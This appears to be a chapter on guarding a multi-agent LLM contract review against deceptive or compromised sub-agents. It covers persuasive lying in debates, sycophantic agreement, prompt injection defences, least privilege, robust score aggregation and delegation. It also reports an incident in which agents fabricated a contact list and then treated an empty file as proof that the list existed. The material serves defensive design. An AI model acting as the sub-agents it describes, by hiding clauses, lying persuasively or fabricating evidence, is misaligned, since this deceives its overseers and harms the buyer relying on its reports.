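Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, tested whether a persuasive style can mislead a judge. One agent explained the correct answer to a question in neutral language, while another argued forcefully for a false answer without admitting any doubt. A judge running on the same model read both arguments in random order and chose one. Neither agent could reply to the other. The experiment used five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and questions that people often get wrong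 because of common myths.

The simplest measure is how often the judge picks the false answer. Agarwal and Khanna also weight each decision by the judge's confidence, c, so that confident mistakes count for more:

weighted error rate = (sum of c over the wrong decisions) / (sum of c over all decisions)

If a judge decides four disputes, getting one wrong with a confidence of 0.9 and three right with a confidence of 0.5 each, its plain error rate is 25%. Weighted by confidence, its error rate is 0.9 / (0.9 + 3 × 0.5) = 37.5%.

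Even the small models could persuade the judge to choose a false answer, and the judge was often confident in that choice. For most models, the weighted rate was lowest when each side had 90 to 120 words. Most models also did worse on ordinary questions than on those designed to trick them. A coordinator therefore can't assume it is safe to judge a dispute by how convincing each side sounds just because the subject is routine, such as a notice period.

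The contest somewhat favoured the liar, since only the liar could use persuasion and the honest agent couldn't answer it. But a coordinator is in much the same position when it decides between a careful contribution and a confident one. In *Debate to Deceive*, Huang, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that a Qwen3-32B fact-checker with no defence gave the wrong verdict in 98.8% of trials when it read misleading passages produced by debating agents and saw no rebuttal.

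### How discussion turns several answers into one

Debate can also do harm when no agent is lying. Wynn and colleagues tested ten combinations of three agents, built from GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, on common-sense questions, MMLU and school maths. They compared the majority answer before debate with the majority answer after two rounds. Debate lowered accuracy in 21 of the 30 comparisons, including all ten for common-sense questions. In the worst case, the accuracy of a group of one Llama and two Mistral agents fell from 40% to 28% on MMLU. In the best case, a group with one agent of each kind improved from 57.8% to 63.4% on the same test.

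Many of the changes were small enough to be chance. For example, when two GPT-4o mini agents debated with one weaker agent, the result got worse in five of six comparisons, but never by more than 2.2 percentage points. Maths was also an exception to the general decline, with six of the ten groups improving.

The losses occurred because more agents switched from a right answer to a wrong one than the reverse. An agent was most likely to give up a right answer when no other agent shared it. This is a serious weakness when looking for omissions, because the sub-agent that finds a hidden clause may well be the only one that does.

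This tendency to agree at the expense of accuracy is called sycophancy. The definition in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) covers both a debater that drops a correct answer to avoid conflict and a judge that repeats a confident answer despite the errors in it.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, offer a simple model of how an agent gives way. Let a be the weight of an agent's belief in its own answer and b the weight of its belief in a peer's answer. When it sees both answers again in the next round, it adds w_self to the first and w_peer to the second. If there are only two possible answers, it switches with probability

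(b + w_peer) / (a + b + w_self + w_peer)

Suppose a sub-agent has read clause 14.3 and gives a weight of 3 to its own answer, that the clause exists, and 1 to a peer's answer, that there is no such clause. If it adds 1 to both weights, it switches to the peer's answer with probability 2/6, or 33%. If it instead adds 4 to the peer's answer and 1 to its own, the probability is 5/9, or 56%, so it will probably abandon a correct answer even though the peer has offered no new evidence.

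Real agents showed a bias towards their peers' answers. On medical questions, copies of the model Qwen2.5-32B that disagreed with a peer adopted the peer's answer 80.0% of the time and kept their own 19.2% of the time. The agents were identical, so the peer's answer deserved no more trust on average than their own. Labelling answers as the agent's own or a peer's pushed agents towards the peer's answer in 18 of 20 combinations of five models and four tests.

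Kumarappan and Mujoo, in *Not Just RLHF*, found the same sycophancy in base models, which have not had the training with human ratings that is often blamed for it. Such training can reward a model for pleasing people. Between 44% and 98% of correct answers changed to incorrect ones, depending on how the researchers framed the other agents' view and how strongly those agents agreed.

After such a discussion, three agents may give the same answer because two of them adopted it from the third. Their answers are then worth only one vote, and the coordinator no longer sees the disagreement that would have prompted it to open the contract.

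A person's opinion can start the same process. In *Too Polite to Disagree*, Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues (2026) gave six open models a question and a user's wrong answer to it. The models then judged over several rounds whether the user was right, seeing only each other's one-word verdicts. Their accuracy fell as the rounds went on.

As a remedy, the researchers ranked the models by how often each had abandoned its own answer to support a user in an earlier test. Showing the agents this ranking of their peers raised the accuracy of the final majority answer by 10.5 percentage points. It also changed how the models influenced one another. When the smallest Llama model changed its view, the new view matched the larger Llama's previous one 10% of the time, down from 21% without the ranking.

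Kasprova and colleagues measured deference to a user, not to other agents, and the largest model they tested had 32 billion parameters. Still, a coordinator that includes its own guess in an assignment is in the same position as that user, and it loses nothing by leaving the guess out. Like any track record, the rankings offer less protection against a deceptive sub-agent.

### Newer models that rarely change their answers

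The latest evidence points to a different problem. Qian ran debates with two or three members on 50 political and social questions, using three GPT-5.6 models, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling. For each turn, Qian instructed the members to be friendly, neutral or hostile.

The instruction strongly affected how much members claimed to agree. Depending on the group, they reported strong agreement in 70.7% to 96.3% of friendly replies and only 9.5% to 19.3% of hostile ones. But their own answers rarely changed, and the option a member chose at its last turn matched its choice at the start of the debate in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons.

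After a peer argued against its earlier statement, Qwen3.8-27B went from completely to mostly agreeing with that statement in 46 of 55 cases, though it generally kept the same option.

These questions have no right answer, so keeping an opinion isn't a mistake, and the results don't show that the same models would resist a lie about a contract. They do suggest that a coordinator should treat an objection alone as weak evidence of an error. An agent told to be critical will produce criticism whether or not anything is wrong. And if models are as firm about facts as they were about opinions, a debate may end with the same answers it started with, after using more compute.

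### Rules for a useful challenge

The harness should record every sub-agent's answer, with its source, before any of them reads another's. The discussion then can't erase a finding, and the coordinator can see which sub-agent changed its answer and whether it had seen new evidence first. The comparisons by Wynn and colleagues in effect test this rule, and a majority vote on the first answers was usually more accurate than one on the final answers. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) likewise favours having copies of one model correct their work in isolation over unguided debate.

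Challengers should cite only evidence that the coordinator can check. For example, a challenger should write "Clause 14.3 ends the contract on a sale" rather than "this summary seems incomplete." If a challenger only suspects an omission, the coordinator can search the contract, but it shouldn't change the row on suspicion alone. None of the debate experiments above tested this rule. The closest support is the experiment in which coordinators stopped adopting a fabricated statement once a verifier quoted the original source. The Challenger and Inspector also repaired much of the damage in faulty code, where they could read the error.

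Choi and colleagues tested hiding who is speaking by removing the labels that told an agent which answer was its own. Without the labels, the Qwen agents adopted the peer's answer 51.2% of the time and otherwise kept their own. They abandoned right answers for wrong ones 64.3% less often, but corrected wrong answers only 14.9% less often. The test covered open models of up to 32 billion parameters. Hiding model names in TrustFork had less consistent results, and neither kind of anonymity removes a confident tone.

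The judge should decide the disputed fact, not which sub-agent argued better. The coordinator can write down the question before reading any arguments, then give the judge only that question and the relevant passages. This would remove most of the sub-agents' opportunity to persuade the judge, but the debate experiments above didn't test it either.

Telling agents to care about the truth doesn't seem to be enough. Wynn and colleagues told their agents that they would earn a payoff for each correct answer, but the number of times agents changed a right answer to a wrong one did not fall significantly, and in many cases it rose.

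### An exchange about contract 47

Without these rules, the sub-agent that hid the clause might win the argument easily. A challenger reads contract 47 and objects that the row omits one way the contract can end. The first sub-agent replies that it has studied the whole termination section, that in practice everyone terminates by notice, and that the challenger has mistaken standard wording for a real risk. The challenger is alone and the reply sounds expert, so the challenger drops its objection. The coordinator then sees two sub-agents agreeing after what looks like a careful review.

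With the rules in place, the harness first records both answers to the question "Does contract 47 end if the customer changes owners?" The first sub-agent answers no. The challenger answers yes and cites clause 14.3. The harness then fetches the full termination section from the buyer's files and gives it to the judge without either sub-agent's name or arguments. The judge sees that clause 14.3 ends the contract as soon as the customer changes owners.

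The first sub-agent may still reply, but only with evidence. If it claims that an amendment deleted the clause, it has to say where the amendment is. If it can't, the coordinator corrects the row. If it can, the coordinator compares the amendment with the supplier's signed copy. A reply that suppliers rarely enforce such clauses doesn't answer the question, though the coordinator can pass it on to the buyer as an opinion.

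The challenger might still give in during the discussion and change its answer to no. But the record would contain its original yes and the reference to clause 14.3, so the coordinator could read that clause in the contract.

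## Limiting what one contribution can change

If every challenger misses clause 14.3 in contract 47, the record contains no "yes" for the coordinator to follow up. A random sample may not include the contract either, and every reader may accept a forged amendment. The coordinator therefore also needs to arrange the work to limit the damage from any lie it never detects.

The expected loss from one contribution is roughly

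p × (1 − d) × L

where p, d and L are again the chance of a falsehood, the chance that a check catches it and the loss if nothing does. Checks raise d, but the coordinator can also lower L. Suppose there is a 1% chance of an undetected lie. If that lie can cost the buyer $2 million, the expected loss is $20,000. If the coordinator has arranged things so that it can cost at most $50,000, the expected loss is $500, even though nobody has become any better at spotting lies.

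To lower L, the coordinator limits a sub-agent's scope, meaning what it may see, what it may return and what its contribution may change. This applies the security principle of least privilege, which gives a component only the access its job requires. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) finds that agents usually break this principle, because by default they can call any tool at any time, even when an attacker may be controlling them. The paper cites a rule from web browsers that no more than two of these three things may occur together: untrusted data, an unsafe implementation and high privilege. A language model that reads the seller's contracts handles untrusted data, and nobody can yet show that its implementation is safe, so under this rule it shouldn't have high privilege.

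### What the sub-agent sees

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) recommend using a separate context for each task and giving agents only the data they are authorised to pass on. The Gradient Institute prepared their report for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources to follow up the 2025 risk analysis by several of the same people. It collects controls from existing research and industry practice.

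These two controls are meant to prevent data leaks, but they also limit lies. If the harness starts a fresh sub-agent for each of the 200 contracts, an instruction hidden in contract 12 can affect only that contract's row. A sub-agent that sees one contract can't compare it with the other 199 to find the lie that would benefit it most, and it will have more trouble recognising a planted contract. If the assignment takes 500 tokens, repeating it 200 times adds 100,000 tokens to the 1.3 million tokens of contracts, or about 8%.

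Separate contexts make it harder to establish facts that span several documents. Contract 60 may refer to a master agreement in another file, which the sub-agent reading it can't open. The sub-agent can report the reference, and the harness can then supply the other file. Separate contexts don't help if an attacker has changed the sub-agents' standing instructions, because all 200 sub-agents start from the same instructions.

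The harness can hide names as well. Reid and colleagues describe agents that work with placeholders while a trusted program keeps the real values and fills them in at the end. If each supplier appears only as "Supplier 47" or "Supplier 112", it is harder for a compromised sub-agent to follow an order to leave out three named companies. A description of the goods may still reveal a supplier's identity. Hiding names also makes it harder to judge how easily the buyer could replace a supplier, so the coordinator should leave that judgement to someone who knows the company.

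A sub-agent that extracts clauses doesn't need to send email or edit files, so it should have no tools for either. Narrow roles needn't make the work worse. Ding and colleagues compared three practical ways of organising sub-agents, and the one with specialised roles, four read-only and two able to make changes, got the best overall score. They used one model, and the score combined how well the coordinator delegated with performance, speed and cost, but did not cover safety.

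### What the sub-agent may return

A fixed format consists of named fields, each with a limited set of permitted values. We can measure how much such a field can convey. A field with k possible values carries at most log₂ k bits, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most 1 bit and a score from 1 to 5 at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3. A row in the clause table could look like this:

| Field | Permitted values | Maximum information |
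|---|---|---|
| Does the contract end if the customer changes owners? | yes, no, unclear | 1.6 bits |
| Who can give notice? | supplier, customer, either, neither | 2.0 bits |
| Notice period in days | 0 to 365 | 8.5 bits |
| Section that supports the answer | one of 50 | 5.6 bits |

That is about 18 bits per contract and 3,500 for the whole table. A free-text summary of 2,000 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, could in theory carry 2,000 × log₂ 100,000, or about 33,000 bits. Readable English carries far less, but it can include an argument that clause 14.3 is harmless or an order to the coordinator, neither of which can be expressed as a number of days.

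*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) uses fixed formats to block injections. The model that reads untrusted text may return only whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a list the designer has approved. The design also limits the length of lists, because a long series of numbers could encode a message. A single number with no upper limit could do the same, so every numeric field needs a range. Even the 3,500 bits in the clause table could hold about 440 characters of text if a program decoded them that way.

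A fixed format also makes gaps visible. Reid and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that asks a booking agent, in free text, for a trip to Sydney. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive based at head office, and books a business-class flight from the wrong airport. With a form, the booking agent would see that the fields for departure airport and cabin class were empty, and ask for the missing details. Similarly, the coordinator can treat an empty change-of-control field as unfinished work rather than a "no".

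None of the four fields covers an unexpected term, such as a supplier's right to double its prices after a sale. The coordinator could add a field for other concerns that accepts only a section number, then read that section in the original contract. A sub-agent could then flag a problem without being able to add arguments that might mislead the coordinator. The seller may have planted an instruction in that section, so a model without tools should read it first.

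A well-formed value can still be false. Jacob and colleagues exclude misleading inputs from the attacks they try to stop, because such inputs don't change the agent's task. In their shopping example, a model turns each customer review into two numbers, one of which rates how strongly the review supports the product, from 0 to 10. A fake review full of praise would get a high score even if the model worked correctly. Similarly, a false "no" in the clause table would still fit the format. Limiting the number of bits restricts what a sub-agent can say, but one bit may determine whether the purchase makes sense.

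### Separating the model that reads from the model that acts

Fixed formats are most useful when one model reads untrusted text and a different model acts. In 2023 Willison proposed such a design, called the Dual LLM pattern. The model with tools never sees untrusted text. A second, "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the text and stores its answer in a variable that the first model can pass on without reading.

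Jacob and colleagues note that this works for showing a user the summary of an email, but not when the next step depends on what the text contains. A bug-fixing agent, for example, can't do much without knowing what the bug reports describe. In their version, the quarantined model may pass the agent the type of bug, the file and the line number. They tried this on prototypes of shopping, calendar and bug-fixing agents, and report that attacks stopped succeeding while the agents stayed useful.

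CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) adds labels to the data. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, a planning model first turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python, before the system reads any untrusted document. To extract a fact from a document, the program calls a quarantined model. The software that runs the program labels every value with its sources and with who may read it, and checks these labels against a policy before each tool call. In the contract case, the policy could forbid sending the company's valuation to any email address that came from the seller's files.

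According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the injection attacks in AgentDojo, a test for agents that use tools, with comparable performance on the tasks. *Twin Agent* (2026) argues that making the plan first suits long tasks such as software engineering poorly, because the agent has to look at results and change its approach. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) objects that some features of Python make it hard to prove in advance where information can flow. CaMeL suits the contract review better because the coordinator knows the steps before it starts: read each file, fill in the fields and compare the rows.

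None of this makes the extracted values true. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) sets an even stricter goal, that an agent's decisions should depend only on the parts of untrusted data that matter for the task. A notice period matters for the task even when it is false, so an agent could meet that goal and still give bad advice. The labels help somewhat, because the coordinator could see from them that a value comes only from the seller's files and then require a second source before advising on an important supplier.

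### Combining scores so that one liar has little influence

The coordinator can also choose how to combine contributions. Suppose five sub-agents score contract 47 for risk from 1 to 5, and a lawyer reads every contract whose combined score is at least 4. Honest sub-agents would give 4, 4, 5, 5 and 5. The table shows what happens when lying sub-agents replace one or more of the 5s with 1s.

| Rule | No liar | One liar | Two liars | Three liars |
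|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.6 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Mean without the highest and lowest score | 4.7 | 4.3 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Median | 5 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Highest score | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

One liar among five can move the mean by up to (5 − 1)/5 = 0.8, which is enough here to keep the lawyer from reading the contract. The median is the middle score when all five are sorted. If the four honest scores in order are h₁ to h₄, one liar can only place the median between h₂ and h₃. Two liars still can't move it outside the range of the honest scores, but three can set it to any score they choose.

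The median is less useful when honest sub-agents disagree. If four honest sub-agents give 2, 2, 5 and 5, a dishonest fifth can put the median anywhere from 2 to 5.

Taking the highest score is better for deciding which contracts need a closer look, because a single honest sub-agent can then trigger a reading no matter how many others lie. Dishonest sub-agents can still waste money by giving every contract a 5. Sending all 200 contracts straight to a lawyer at $500 each would cost $100,000. If the coordinator first reads each contract's 400-token termination section itself, checking 200 false alarms takes only 80,000 tokens.

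Software has to apply these rules. If the coordinator instead reads five reports and forms an impression, a well-written report from a dishonest sub-agent may outweigh the other four, and none of the limits in the table apply.

### What separate processing can guarantee

The same approach works for documents. Suppose the coordinator wants to know the usual notice period for a type of machine part and finds ten documents that mention it. If one sub-agent reads all ten together, a single false document may decide its answer, as it often did in Salesforce's tests. The coordinator can instead give each document to a separate sub-agent and have software count the answers, so that each false document can change only one of the ten answers.

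This gives a guarantee. Let k be the largest number of false documents the coordinator expects, and let the leading answer be ahead of the next one by M votes. A false document can take one vote from an answer and give it to a rival, which changes the margin by 2. So if

M > 2k

the leading answer would also have won if every document had been genuine. With seven votes against three, M is 4. The result is safe from one false document but not from two.

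The guarantee depends on k being right, and an attacker who can plant one document can often plant several. It also requires that the sub-agents not see one another's documents or answers, and that they give the same answer whenever they read the same document. The guarantee covers only the effect of false documents, so the winning answer may still be wrong if most of the genuine documents are wrong. The method takes ten readings when one might have been enough, and it fails when the answer requires combining facts from two documents.

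The contract case seldom has enough sources for this. For contract 47, the buyer might have the seller's file, the supplier's signed copy and a letter that describes the terms. If all three agree, M is 3 and one forgery can't have changed the result. If they split two to one, the guarantee no longer holds and someone has to find out which document is false.

### Proposing, checking and executing

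A false row does more harm once someone acts on it. If the coordinator asks some suppliers for their consent to the purchase, each letter reveals a sale that may still be confidential, and nobody can take the letter back.

Three components should therefore share this step. A sub-agent proposes an email to a supplier. A checker that has no access to email compares the proposal with the contract. A simple program then sends the approved text and can send nothing else. If one agent did all three, a single false belief or hidden instruction would be enough to send the email. With separate roles, an attacker also has to get past the checker. The checker needs its own access to the evidence and must be separate from the sub-agent that makes the change, whereas TrustFork's version of this defence uses the same sub-agent for both.

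Reid and colleagues warn of a related failure called the confused deputy. An agent without permission to do something asks an agent that has it, and the second agent assumes that someone has approved the request. They recommend checking authority at the moment of each sensitive action. In their example, a company lets an agent spend $20,000 on servers, then corrects the limit to $10,000 during the negotiations. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new one. They also recommend cooling-off periods, which give people time to cancel a deal before it takes effect.

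Checks should come before steps that can't be undone. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, contrasts drafting an email, which is reversible, with sending one, which isn't. If a reversible step fails, the work can be reassigned automatically. If a step is both irreversible and important, agents should ask for explicit confirmation before taking it, and a failure should stop the process or be referred to a person.

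People who get too many approval requests stop reading them properly, which Tomašev and colleagues compare to alarm fatigue. A manager at the buying company may read ten letters to suppliers carefully but, given two hundred, approve the last hundred without looking. Reid and colleagues suggest limiting each reviewer's load and adding known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. Automated rules can handle low-risk, reversible steps in place of a human reviewer.

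### When a sub-agent delegates further

A sub-agent may also hand part of its work to another agent. Suppose agent A, the coordinator, gives all 200 contracts to agent B, and B gives 20 of them, including contract 47, to agent C. A may not know that C exists.

Tomašev and colleagues propose shrinking permissions at every step, so C may read its 20 contracts and nothing else. B checks C's work and passes on C's results with a signed statement, called an attestation, about what C did and how well. A then has to verify B's own work and whether B properly checked C's. A has to trust B's ability to check, which an outside body could certify.

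They also want an agent to delegate a task only if someone can verify the result. If a task is too subjective or complex to verify, the agent should keep dividing it. For example, "Review this contract" would become a list of smaller questions, such as whether the contract ends on a sale.

Liability follows the same chain. If C's error costs A money, A claims against B, and B claims against C. Responsibility can become hard to trace in a long chain, so the proposal includes "liability firebreaks", points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the user for new authority.

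These ideas make most sense when B and C belong to other companies, which have money to lose. If the buyer owns all the agents, it has no one else to claim against. Reid and colleagues point out that an AI system can't be punished or held answerable. A claim also comes too late to prevent a bad purchase, and nobody will make one if the lie is never discovered. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that verification adds delay and computing costs, and suggest skipping most of the procedure for short, low-risk tasks. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes a framework but doesn't test it experimentally.

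A digital signature is a mark that only the holder of a secret key can produce and anyone can verify. If C signs the row "either party, 90 days' notice" and B changes it, A can detect the change, and C can't later deny having sent the row. But C can sign a false row as easily as a true one, and a compromised sub-agent still has its key. B may then sign a statement that C's work was excellent, and every signature in the chain will be valid even though the clause is still missing. Reid and colleagues note that signed records do "not prove the action happened" and only commit the signer to their accuracy.

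The coordinator should therefore ask B for C's original rows, with section numbers, as well as B's summary of them. It can then read those sections of the contract directly, without relying on either agent.

Provenance, the record of where each piece of information came from, also helps after the coordinator discovers a lie. Reid and colleagues recommend tagging data with its origin and carrying the tag through every later step. If the row for contract 47 turns out to be false, the coordinator can find every result that used that row, including the estimate of the company's value. This works only if the results stay separate. If the coordinator reads everything in one context before writing its advice, each sentence of the advice might depend on any row.

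A case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital environment, shows what can happen without such tags. In 2025 an agent running OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent, asked to look up the list, created an empty file with a matching name. Other agents then took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. Reid and colleagues argue that a tag showing who created the file, and on what evidence, would have distinguished the file from a real list.

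### A scheme for the 200 contracts

For the purchase, the coordinator could give each kind of contribution its own limit and check.

| Contribution | Limit | Check | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of termination clauses | Fresh sub-agent for each contract, fixed fields, no tools, no supplier names | Second reader from another model family; the coordinator searches the files and reads every termination section | A clause elsewhere in the contract that both readers miss or hide |
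| Summary of obligations | Background only; it can't change a row or the advice | The coordinator opens the original clause before using a statement | Slanted emphasis that affects what the coordinator looks into |
| Risk scores | Three scorers; a 4 or 5 from any of them triggers a reading | The coordinator reads the section and sends serious cases to the lawyer | All three score too low |
| Status report | It can't reduce the number of checks | The harness's execution record | A sub-agent that opened a file but ignored part of it |
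| Proposed letter to a supplier | A separate program sends it | A checker compares it with the contract, then a person approves it | An approver who is careless or lacks part of the story |

The lawyer also reads the contracts of the ten suppliers that the buyer's production staff consider critical, plus ten others chosen at random. At $500 each, that costs $10,000. The harness mixes in three planted contracts with change-of-control clauses.

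This arrangement uses about 4.8 million tokens, moderately more than the 3.9 million needed if three sub-agents each read everything once. With a 500-token assignment for each contract, one pass through the files takes 1.4 million tokens, so two readers and the summary take 4.2 million. The three scorers read only the termination sections, which the harness fetches from the files, and use about 540,000. The coordinator's search and its own reading of those sections add 92,000.

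A lie about contract 47 is now unlikely to succeed. The contract is on the production staff's list, so the lawyer reads it. Even without the list, the coordinator would find clause 14.3 when it read the termination section.

Suppose instead that one of the other 190 contracts has a change-of-control clause in a schedule at the back, with wording that the search doesn't pick up. Losing that supplier would cost $20,000. The lawyer's random sample includes the contract about 5% of the time. If both readers are honest and have the correlated error rates from the earlier example, both miss the clause 4.5% of the time. The expected loss is then about

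0.045 × 0.95 × $20,000 ≈ $850

If one reader lies, only the other can report the clause. That reader misses it 10% of the time, so the expected loss rises to about $1,900. If both readers hide the clause, the expected loss rises to about $19,000. The checks have almost completely failed in that case, but the buyer still can't lose more than $20,000 on this contract.

That limit depends on a complete list of critical suppliers. If the production staff leave out a supplier that the factory can't do without, the loss could again be $2 million, so someone from another department should review the list. The seller could also have forged a document that every reader, including the lawyer, takes as genuine. Once the buyer is free to reveal the sale, it can ask the critical suppliers for signed copies of their contracts. It can also have the seller guarantee in the purchase agreement that no supplier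 contract ends because of the sale, so that the seller has to pay if a forged file hides a clause that ends one.

The scheme depends on the harness, which hides the names, enforces the formats, draws the random sample and blocks unapproved letters. An attacker who controls the harness can remove all of these limits, so no sub-agent should have permission to change it.
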